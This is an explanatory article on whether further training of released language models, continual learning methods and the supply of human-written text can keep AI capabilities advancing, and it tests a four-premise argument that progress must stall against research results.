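# Can Updating AI Models with New Data Keep Their Capabilities Advancing, or Must Progress Stall?

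## How models are trained, released and updated, and the argument that they must stall

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and they underlie products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model processes text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word, and stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer trains a model on a very large body of data, releases it, and within months trains it further or replaces it with a better one. Each round needs data, but the supply of human-written text is limited, and a released model does not retain what its users tell it. These two facts are the basis for an argument that progress in AI must eventually stall.

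### From raw text to a released model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the token that actually followed would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

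Developers track pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity: the average error in predicting the next token of text that they kept out of training. For a held-out text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If that probability is only one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. A lower loss is better, but the number depends heavily on the held-out text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI figures for 13 models, all measured on one fixed set drawn from OpenAI's own code. Anthropic published a curve for its Claude models in December 2026, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes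 of the two curves can be compared.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer typically trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. One widely used RL method is GRPO, one of eight ways to update a model that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in four passes a test and scores 1 while the other three score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25, before any rescaling. A penalty keeps the model from moving too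 far from where it started.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the top bracket on the form, so the true figure could be much higher. The sources include web pages, code, licensed and private datasets, physical texts the company acquired, chats from users who allowed it, and synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote or rewrote. The same list covers the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

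A model's weights stop changing when it is released. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that a user who tells the model it did a good job has no effect on them. The model's knowledge therefore ends at a fixed date, called its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 5, so the model was about two months behind at release. The gap is often longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a cutoff of 18 May, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) from the software directory TrustList.

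A released model may have a successor within three months. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, its top general-access model, on 9 June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, twelve weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks after that, on 9 November. Old versions remain available for a time after a successor is released. Anthropic will retire Fable 5.2 no sooner than November 2027, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

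### Four things people call an update

Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as an upgrade, which describes its place in the product line but not how the company made it. Anthropic could have pretrained a new base model, or kept an old one and changed the steps after pretraining. The difference matters here because a post-deployment update is either a change to the weights of a released model or a successor trained from the same base model. A successor with a new base model is a replacement. In everyday use, "update" covers four procedures, one of which does not change the weights.

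A developer can resume pretraining where it left off, using text written after the cutoff. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) rates this as more practical for refreshing facts than starting pretraining from scratch. It names catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a network trains on something new, as the main risk. Researchers openly continue pretraining models whose weights anyone can download, but it is harder to establish how often companies do this with the models they sell. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the order of the stages and the kinds of data, but not whether pretraining began from random weights. Its data summary has "Not applicable" in the field for dependencies on other models, which hints that Opus 5 was not simply an earlier Claude with more training. The card for Fable 5.2 adds little, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos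 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training summary and earlier ones.

The developer can instead keep the base model and redo the post-training with new examples or tasks. OpenAI's summer changes to GPT-5.6 Sol look like this kind of update. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that on 6 August 2026 the company put a new version of the model into ChatGPT under the old name, tuned for shorter, more direct answers and better factual reliability. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the version behind its Work and Codex products did not change. Two different models therefore had the same name. The retained name and the narrow change in behaviour suggest, but do not prove, that they share a base model. OpenAI did much the same in October with two models it had already released, publishing *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)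 as the safety documentation for their "October 2026 update".

Data from use can also feed retraining on a far shorter cycle. The clearest example is Tab, a specialised model from the coding-assistant company Cursor, which updates it several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend (2025) in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. The process is slower for general models. Anthropic, for example, may collect a chat with the user's permission and train on it later. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that providers usually update their models at intervals of weeks to months, not after each conversation.

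The fourth procedure changes what the model can read and leaves its weights alone. A chatbot that searches the web gives the model the pages it finds along with the user's question. A memory feature does the same with notes from earlier chats, stored in a separate database. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, has grown large. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's as 1,050,000 tokens, or roughly 800,000 English words. Notes are also easy to correct. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a developer can delete a harmful document from the database, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

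In late 2026 the big developers relied mainly on releasing new versions every few weeks or months, and used search and notes to keep models current between releases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces one such numbered release. Retraining several times a day was rare. Continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of new data or experience while keeping what it learned before, was rarer still. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and the main releases of 2026 were still separate, finished versions.

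### Newer knowledge is not greater ability

Training a model on recent news updates its knowledge but may not improve its reasoning. For example, a model whose knowledge ends in May could learn from June's news who won a June election without getting any better at finding the error in a proof or repairing a program.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six small open models, with one to eight billion weights each, and continued pretraining them on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on questions from daily news and on thirteen general tests, including basic arithmetic and school science. Five of the six models improved on news from after their cutoff, by at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model's average on the thirteen general tests changed by more than 0.01. Several of those tests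 depend on factual recall as well as reasoning, so they only roughly separate the two, but the results fit the election example.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also make a model better at mathematics without teaching it anything about recent events. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests these two kinds of change separately. It uses change over "space" for cases where a model meets a new kind of task and needs a new skill, and change over "time" for cases where the task stays the same but the facts change. To test change over time, its experiments use monthly copies of Wikipedia and pick out the facts that changed from one copy to the next.

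Knowledge and skill overlap in practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding model trained in January that has no information about software libraries released in March. Its programming skill is intact, but it will fail at some tasks until it gets the documentation. Pasting the documentation into its context window may be enough, so when a model fails, it is worth checking whether it lacked a fact or the skill to use it.

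### The argument that progress must stall

In a stall, capability stops rising, while in a slowdown it keeps rising at a lower rate. If the best score on a test had been rising by ten points a year and then rose by only four, that would be a slowdown. After five years at the lower rate, the score would be twenty points higher, whereas in a stall it would be unchanged. The test must leave room for higher scores, because a score that stays at 100% is not evidence of a stall.

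The argument that progress must stall is about frontier capability, meaning what the strongest existing models can do. It concerns the whole succession of models, since nobody disputes that an individual model with fixed weights stays roughly as capable as it was at release. A flat loss curve would not establish the claim, because loss is measured on the base model before reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability. If he is right, the base models could level off while the finished models kept improving.

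In its full form the argument has four premises:

1. Rising capability needs ever more fresh data.
2. The supply of fresh human-made data is nearly used up.
3. Nothing else can replace it.
4. Further training of released models cannot make up the difference.

Therefore capability must stall. The sections that follow test each premise against the evidence.

Premise 1 seems plausible because of pretraining, where "fresh" means text that the model has not already trained on. The premise is that fresh text is needed, and even if developers have used more text for each new generation, that alone does not show that they had to. The premise would be false if better training methods or more computing power could make models more capable using the same text.

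Whether Premise 2 is true depends on how one measures the supply of text. The relevant measure is the effective data stock, the amount of usable text after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The raw number of words on the internet is a poor guide because much of the text is of little use for training and developers can use good text more than once. Because of the word "nearly", the premise can be true even if the supply keeps growing, but more slowly than developers would like.

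Premise 3 is false if some substitute for human text can keep frontier capability rising, even if it doesn't match human text everywhere. There are at least three candidates. The first is synthetic data, and the second is practice on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as a program that comes with tests or a formal proof. The third is data that developers collect from the people who use their models, as Anthropic does.

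Premise 4 rules out the reply, open to someone who accepts the first three premises, that a released model could go on learning from its work as an employee does. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, as Transformer recounts, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed on Patel's podcast. That complaint is about how useful and general models can become, and it would apply even if data were plentiful, whereas the stall argument uses the same limitation to argue that progress must stall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different view that August, saying the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also treats the missing ability as a real obstacle, but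 one that could be overcome soon if recent techniques scale.

The gains from further training depend on how much a network forgets and on its plasticity, which is how well it can still learn after earlier training. A model that kept everything it knew could still be a poor candidate for updating if it learned little from new material. *Learning, Fast and Slow* proposes to ease both problems by storing the lessons of a particular task in the model's context, where the text can change quickly, while the weights change slowly and stay closer to the base model.

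The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold in full. If human text grows scarce but more expensive substitutes exist, progress may slow without stopping. Progress could also be uneven. Computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming but far fewer in legal advice or fiction, so capability might keep rising in mathematics and programming after it has levelled off in the other two.

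## Training a released model further: what it gains and what it forgets

Premise 4 is that further training of released models cannot make up for a shortage of fresh data. Two long-standing findings about neural networks support it: catastrophic forgetting, and a loss of plasticity in networks that train through many changes of task. Remedies for both problems work well in small models, mostly those with one to fourteen billion weights. How well they work in the strongest commercial models is largely unknown.

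### How new training overwrites old skills

Training adjusts a model by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training software works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the current batch.

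Each training step uses only the data in the current batch, and the learning rate sets the step's size. If a batch contains only chemistry questions, the step may weaken the model's French, because many of the same weights are used for both. With no French sentences in the batch, getting worse at French doesn't raise the loss.

Two weights, a and b, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the model does the old task perfectly when a = 1 and the new task perfectly when a + b = 3. It starts with a = 1 and b = 0. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient on the new task is the same for both weights, so training raises them equally until a = 2 and b = 1. The model then does the new task perfectly, but is off by 1 on the old one. Training on a mixture of old and new examples would have reached a = 1 and b = 2, which satisfies both tasks.

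Catastrophic forgetting is the same kind of damage in a whole network. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, but its causes in large models are still unclear. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, searched for a quantity that predicts how much a network will forget. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing, then continued with the digits alone and measured the damage to its performance on clothing. The size of the change in the weights was a poor guide, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The best guide, which accounted for 96%, was how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original answers. They measured that distance by the KL divergence:

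KL divergence = the average, over the original model's answers, of log(original probability ÷ new probability).

In language models, the same measure accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills more. The cause could be interference, as in the two-weight example, or a limit on how much the network can hold.

### How a network can stop learning

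A network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks well but learns new ones badly. Psychologists reported the effect around the turn of the century. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the fullest demonstration. It used a long series of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the networks learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a lasting fall in scores meant that the networks were learning less well. On early tasks they got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse.

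A second experiment separated this from forgetting. An 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of picture, adding five at a time, with all the earlier pictures still in its training set. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the hundredth its accuracy was 5% lower.

Part of the cause is that some units in the network stop learning. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold. If training pushes a unit below the threshold for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. Dohare and colleagues found that these dormant units multiplied as training went on, while the other units grew more alike. The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, with worse results. They trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO, a method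 that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small operation to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, the software keeps a running average of its usefulness: the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
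2. At each training step, it selects a tiny fraction of the least useful units, passing over any that it replaced recently.
3. It gives each selected unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the fresh unit does not at first affect the network's answers.

In the 100-class experiment, this method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 steps, and the network no longer lost plasticity. The robot kept improving throughout when training also pulled all weights slightly towards zero.

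It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Dohare and colleagues didn't test any, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs costing millions of dollars each. They also found that the loss was worst in small networks and might not appear over a small number of tasks. A company that updates a base model a few times before replacing it makes far fewer than 2,000 updates, but each one is a much bigger task than telling cats from houses.

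The closest evidence for language models concerns weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.9999 before adding the usual correction. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of several families and sizes with different amounts of decay, then trained them further on six sets of problems with worked reasoning, including mathematics and medicine. Models pretrained with stronger decay learned the new tasks better, and settings above the usual 0.1 sometimes worked best. Some models with a worse pretraining loss did better after further training, so a developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss may get one that updates poorly. Han and colleagues suggest that decay makes information inside the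 model more accessible, simplifies its attention patterns (how it relates tokens to one another) and keeps it from fitting the pretraining text too closely. It is not yet known whether the benefit holds in much larger models.

### What eleven years of newer text adds

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Apple researchers, is the most thorough test of further pretraining on newer text. It used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with one or three billion weights trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on the later snapshots in order, with the same number of tokens from each. In the longer runs, a three-billion-weight model trained on 440 billion tokens in all.

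For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years, on all the text available by then. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the single updated model.

Two adjustments helped updating the most. The first is to raise the learning rate in each monthly round and then lower it again, because pretraining ends with a rate so close to zero that the model barely changes. The best peak rate was a thirtieth of the original pretraining peak, and higher peaks made every result worse. Lowering the peak further over the months reduced forgetting but also slowed the learning of new text.

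The second adjustment is replay, which mixes old data with the new. In the most practical version, half of each month's tokens came from the new snapshot and half came in equal parts from all the earlier ones. Li and colleagues also tried giving every month an equal share. That protected old knowledge well, but by the hundredth month only 1% of the training text was new, and the model learned too little from it.

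The table gives results for the three-billion-weight models. Each figure is the model's log-perplexity minus that of a model trained from scratch on text up to July 2024, so zero means the two models did equally well and lower is better. In every row but the first, the test text dates from about the same time as the model's latest training text.

| Test material | New text only | Half old text | Half old text and falling peak rate | Retrained every two years |
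|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Manual for NumPy, an older software library | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Manual for PyTorch, released in 2016 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |

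With both adjustments, the updated model performed about as well on old web pages as the models retrained from scratch. It did better on current pages, partly because a model retrained every two years is out of date for much of that time. When Li and colleagues compared models with the same cutoff and the same number of training tokens, the one trained from scratch still performed better.

Replay helped with subjects that change slowly and hurt with those that change fast. Much of the web's material on mathematics was already there before 2016, and a model trained only on new pages gradually lost it. For PyTorch, replay meant that half the training used pages that mostly predate the software. A developer therefore cannot choose one ratio of old to new text that is best for everything. Wikipedia showed no such split. With both adjustments, the updated model beat the retrained ones on facts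 that had changed (0.027 against 0.035) and on facts that had not (0.022 against 0.030).

None of this training made the models much more capable. On a set of 22 general tests of knowledge and language understanding, the model trained only on the May 2013 snapshot scored 48.5. After training on eleven more years of web text, the best of the longer runs scored 50.1, and the model trained from scratch on the whole period scored 50.6. Premise 4 looks close to right for further pretraining on ordinary web text, at least at this scale. The results differ when the further training teaches a skill.

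### Learning from the model's own answers

The usual way to teach a model a skill is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on answers it produces itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods on the three-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They taught it mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tracked its scores on six general tests. They ran dozens of versions with different settings, so a poor choice of settings could not explain the outcome.

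Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the general scores stayed almost flat. Fine-tuning could reach similar levels on the new task, but the general scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model with seven billion weights also lost less of its earlier ability under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when it was trained to pick up a can.

The difference comes from where each method gets its training answers. Suppose a model answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the model and favours the correct ones. In the ideal case it removes C and leaves A and B in their old proportion, at 67% and 33%. If the examples for fine-tuning happen always to use B, the model moves towards answering B every time. Averaged over the new model's answers, the KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.6),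 or 0.51, in the ideal case of reinforcement learning, and log(1/0.2), or 1.61, once fine-tuning has made the model always answer B. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model.

They also checked that the model's own answers were the cause, rather than another feature of reinforcement learning. A version that learned only from its correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot as little as the version trained with full reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, they worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The big developers already rely on reinforcement learning after pretraining, so these results are encouraging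 for repeated updates of one base model. The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it needs some way to score the answers.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no score. It uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. Both receive a question, but the teacher also receives an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own words. The student writes a response, and at each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns from its own responses, and the teacher stays close to it because both come from the same model. On a tool-use task, the teacher's distance from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

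One test of self-distillation used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 had never seen. After continued pretraining on the articles themselves, the model answered only 9% of questions with every detail right. It reached 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the three scores were 7%, 80% and 98%. How a developer presents new material can evidently matter more than whether the model trains on it, so a low score after continued pretraining is weak evidence that the weights cannot absorb the facts.

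With self-distillation, the same model also learned chemistry, tool use and medical questions one after another and kept each skill while learning the next. With fine-tuning, each skill faded once training moved on. The advantage of self-distillation grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of the expert's answer. It did worse than fine-tuning at three billion weights, but four points better at seven billion and seven points better at fourteen billion. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took four times as long. Some forgetting remained, and the method did not work well for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. That limit matters here because a large change in how a model works is the kind of update that could advance frontier capability.

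### Google's sleep framework

A different approach is to add room in the model for new knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Google Research announced a method in *The sleep framework* in which a model alternates between taking in new data and a "sleep" phase without any. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Its main design arranges parts of the network in a chain, where some parts update often and others rarely. Sleep moves knowledge from the fast parts to the slow ones before the fast parts change again.

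In the first stage of sleep, the software adds a small set of new weights to a slower part of the model and freezes everything else, so the new knowledge cannot overwrite what the old weights hold. The model as it was before the update acts as teacher. The enlarged model writes text, and the software trains the new weights to match the teacher's probabilities on that text, then to complete passages that the teacher wrote. Afterwards the software clears the temporary weights in the faster part for reuse.

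The second stage is "dreaming". The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, and the software keeps the pieces likely to change the model most, plus a few at random. The software then trains a separate copy of the model on each of these pieces and rewards the model for the pieces that made a copy better at the task. Over time the model learns to write more useful practice material.

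The gains were uneven. Consolidation alone, without dreaming, raised an eight-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO. On the 2025 edition, it gained less than a point. In a test of new facts from 200 passages, the model answered 31.9% of questions correctly before training, 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 36.2% with the method but no dreaming, and 46.2% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on text that the model wrote for itself. On a set of abstract puzzles, the method succeeded 80% of the time, against 72.5% for the best earlier method, but the difference means little because the test had only eight puzzles.

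Behrouz and colleagues worked with models of one to eight billion weights and a modest number of sleep phases. Each consolidation uses up some spare capacity in the model's slower parts, and nobody has shown what happens after running a sleep phase every night for a year.

### No method handled every kind of change

Researchers who propose a method usually test it on problems that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, nearly always using one Qwen model with eight billion weights. Some methods changed the weights, some changed only the instructions or notes the model reads, and two compressed context into small or temporary changes to the model.

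When the model moved from tool use to finance questions to biology, only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best versions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

The methods ranked differently when the model had to learn what had changed between successive monthly copies of Wikipedia while keeping the rest of its knowledge intact. Self-distillation lowered its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights, gaining 6.2 points in its best month with little harm to the unchanged facts. But GRPO did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, because luck decides many of those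 outcomes and the method rewards lucky guesses. Self-distillation raised the model's score on that task from near 50% to about 62% on later years.

Self-distillation did poorly on changed facts in the July comparison but reached 89% on natural disasters. The two experiments differed in two ways. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer to read. In the July comparison, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which still gave the old facts. The disasters of 2025 also added to what the model had learned, while the changed facts required correcting it. The July comparison is therefore better evidence that corrections are hard than that self-distillation cannot make them.

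The last setting was a chain of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. The eight-billion-weight model could not complete any chain of three or more steps. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. Further training therefore gave a weak model abilities it had not shown before. But the stronger model already had those abilities, so the result does not show that frontier models can improve this way.

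### Can notes do the job instead?

Changing the weights is delicate, so a developer could instead leave them alone and give the model the information it needs as text. *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey, treats updating the weights after release as only the classical case of continual learning, and also includes methods that store what a system has learned outside the weights.

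The results give this view some support. In the natural-disaster test, a model that looked up the right article answered 91% of questions with every detail correct, two points more than self-distillation and with no risk to its other skills. The articles totaled 200,000 tokens, which was too long for that model's context window but would fit five times over in GPT-6.2 Astra's. Notes can also record lessons from experience. In the email program, a larger Qwen model that kept a "playbook" of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights.

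One reply is that the 91% came from a search tool that always returned the correct article, which no real search does. Deciding what to write down is also hard because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) points out, an agent has to choose what to remember before it knows what will come next. Anthropic uses a process that it too calls "dreaming" to organise the stored memories and correct mistakes. Notes can also lead to a kind of forgetting. In the Wikipedia test, GEPA learned the changed facts better than any other method, but its edits to the instructions lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26.

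Reading also seems to be a weaker way to acquire a skill than training. Behrouz and colleagues gave a model material on two languages it had not seen in pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. When the model relied on its context alone, it translated much worse than when it studied either language by itself. With three rounds of consolidation into the weights, it kept nearly all of its ability in both. The two approaches can work together, with notes for facts that change every week and training for skills that last. No one has yet shown that notes can improve the strongest models' reasoning beyond what their weights already support.

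### Starting again from scratch

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by training a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. There is then no earlier training stage to forget, and the network starts with its full plasticity. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to incorporate a substantial amount of new data. Behrouz and colleagues regard it as effective but too expensive to do often.

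This weakens premise 4 as a step in the argument for a stall. Even if companies could not update their released models, they could still replace them with models that might benefit from better methods, more computing power and newer data. But retraining does not create new text, so if fresh text were indispensable and running out, the new model would face the same shortage as the old one.

Retraining a model from scratch takes more computation than updating it, and the gap grows steeply as retraining becomes more frequent. In *TiC-LM*, retraining seven times in eleven years took 1.16 trillion tokens, while continuously updating one model took 440 billion. Retraining every month by the same rule would have taken about 19 trillion, more than forty times as much as updating. Retraining therefore suits occasional new base models, while updates and notes, which need less computation, can cover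 the months in between.

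## How much human-written data exists and how fast more arrives

Premise 2 is that the supply of fresh human-made data is nearly used up. That supply consists of a stock of existing text and a yearly flow of new text. Developers can use only some of each, because much text is private, repetitive or badly written, and some owners refuse to let AI companies use it. A large stock can make up for a small flow for years. For example, a developer that had used a tenth of the stock could double its training set three times before it had to depend on new writing.

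### Counting the text on the web

The best-known estimate of the stock comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made a first attempt, which they rebuilt in June 2024. Nobody has a list of all web pages, so they worked out the size of Google's index from its search results. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Using 100 such words, they arrived at a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

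250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

After allowing for uncertainty in each factor, they put the median at 510 trillion.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the raw total of 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition, and estimates an effective data stock of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. Developers can train on good text several times, though each pass adds less than the one before. For illustration, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and if repetition makes each of those worth three, the effective stock is about 300 trillion. The published estimate therefore corresponds to much less distinct text, perhaps 100 trillion tokens.

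Hugging Face's public dataset *FineWeb* provides a partial check on Epoch's figures. It contains 18.5 trillion tokens of cleaned English text that Common Crawl collected between 2013 and June 2025. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so similar cleaning in every language might produce around 41 trillion tokens. That is within the 13 to 52 trillion that Epoch's figures imply for Common Crawl. The 41 trillion figure is probably too high, because Hugging Face removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that appeared in five crawls may count five times.

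### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

In 2022 the Epoch team predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They estimated the supply at only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The estimate grew about thirtyfold in two years, mainly because researchers learned to use more of the existing text. Experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

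The new forecast compares this larger stock with the growth of training sets. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 138 trillion tokens in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection that limits training sets to what future computing power could handle. Their median estimate for when training sets would use the whole stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

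The date also depends on how large developers make their models. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per weight. Companies often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run, though slightly worse. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per weight. For the same computation, raising the ratio fivefold takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a fivefold increase would use up the stock by 2027, and a hundredfold increase by 2025.

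Tamay Besiroglu, a member of the team, told Fortune (2024), "There is a serious bottleneck here." But the team expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data, other media or methods that need less data, and did not forecast a stall. Their forecast supports premise 2 but goes against premise 3, that nothing else can replace human text.

### Training sets since "peak data"

In December 2024, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Ilya Sutskever said that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining as researchers then knew it would end and that other methods would take over, but he did not conclude that AI would stop improving.

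Developers of open models often publish the size of their training sets, so we can see what happened next. Most of the figures below come from a list by Epoch AI. The 2026 figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and from reporting on DeepSeek-V4 by The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Open model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
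| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

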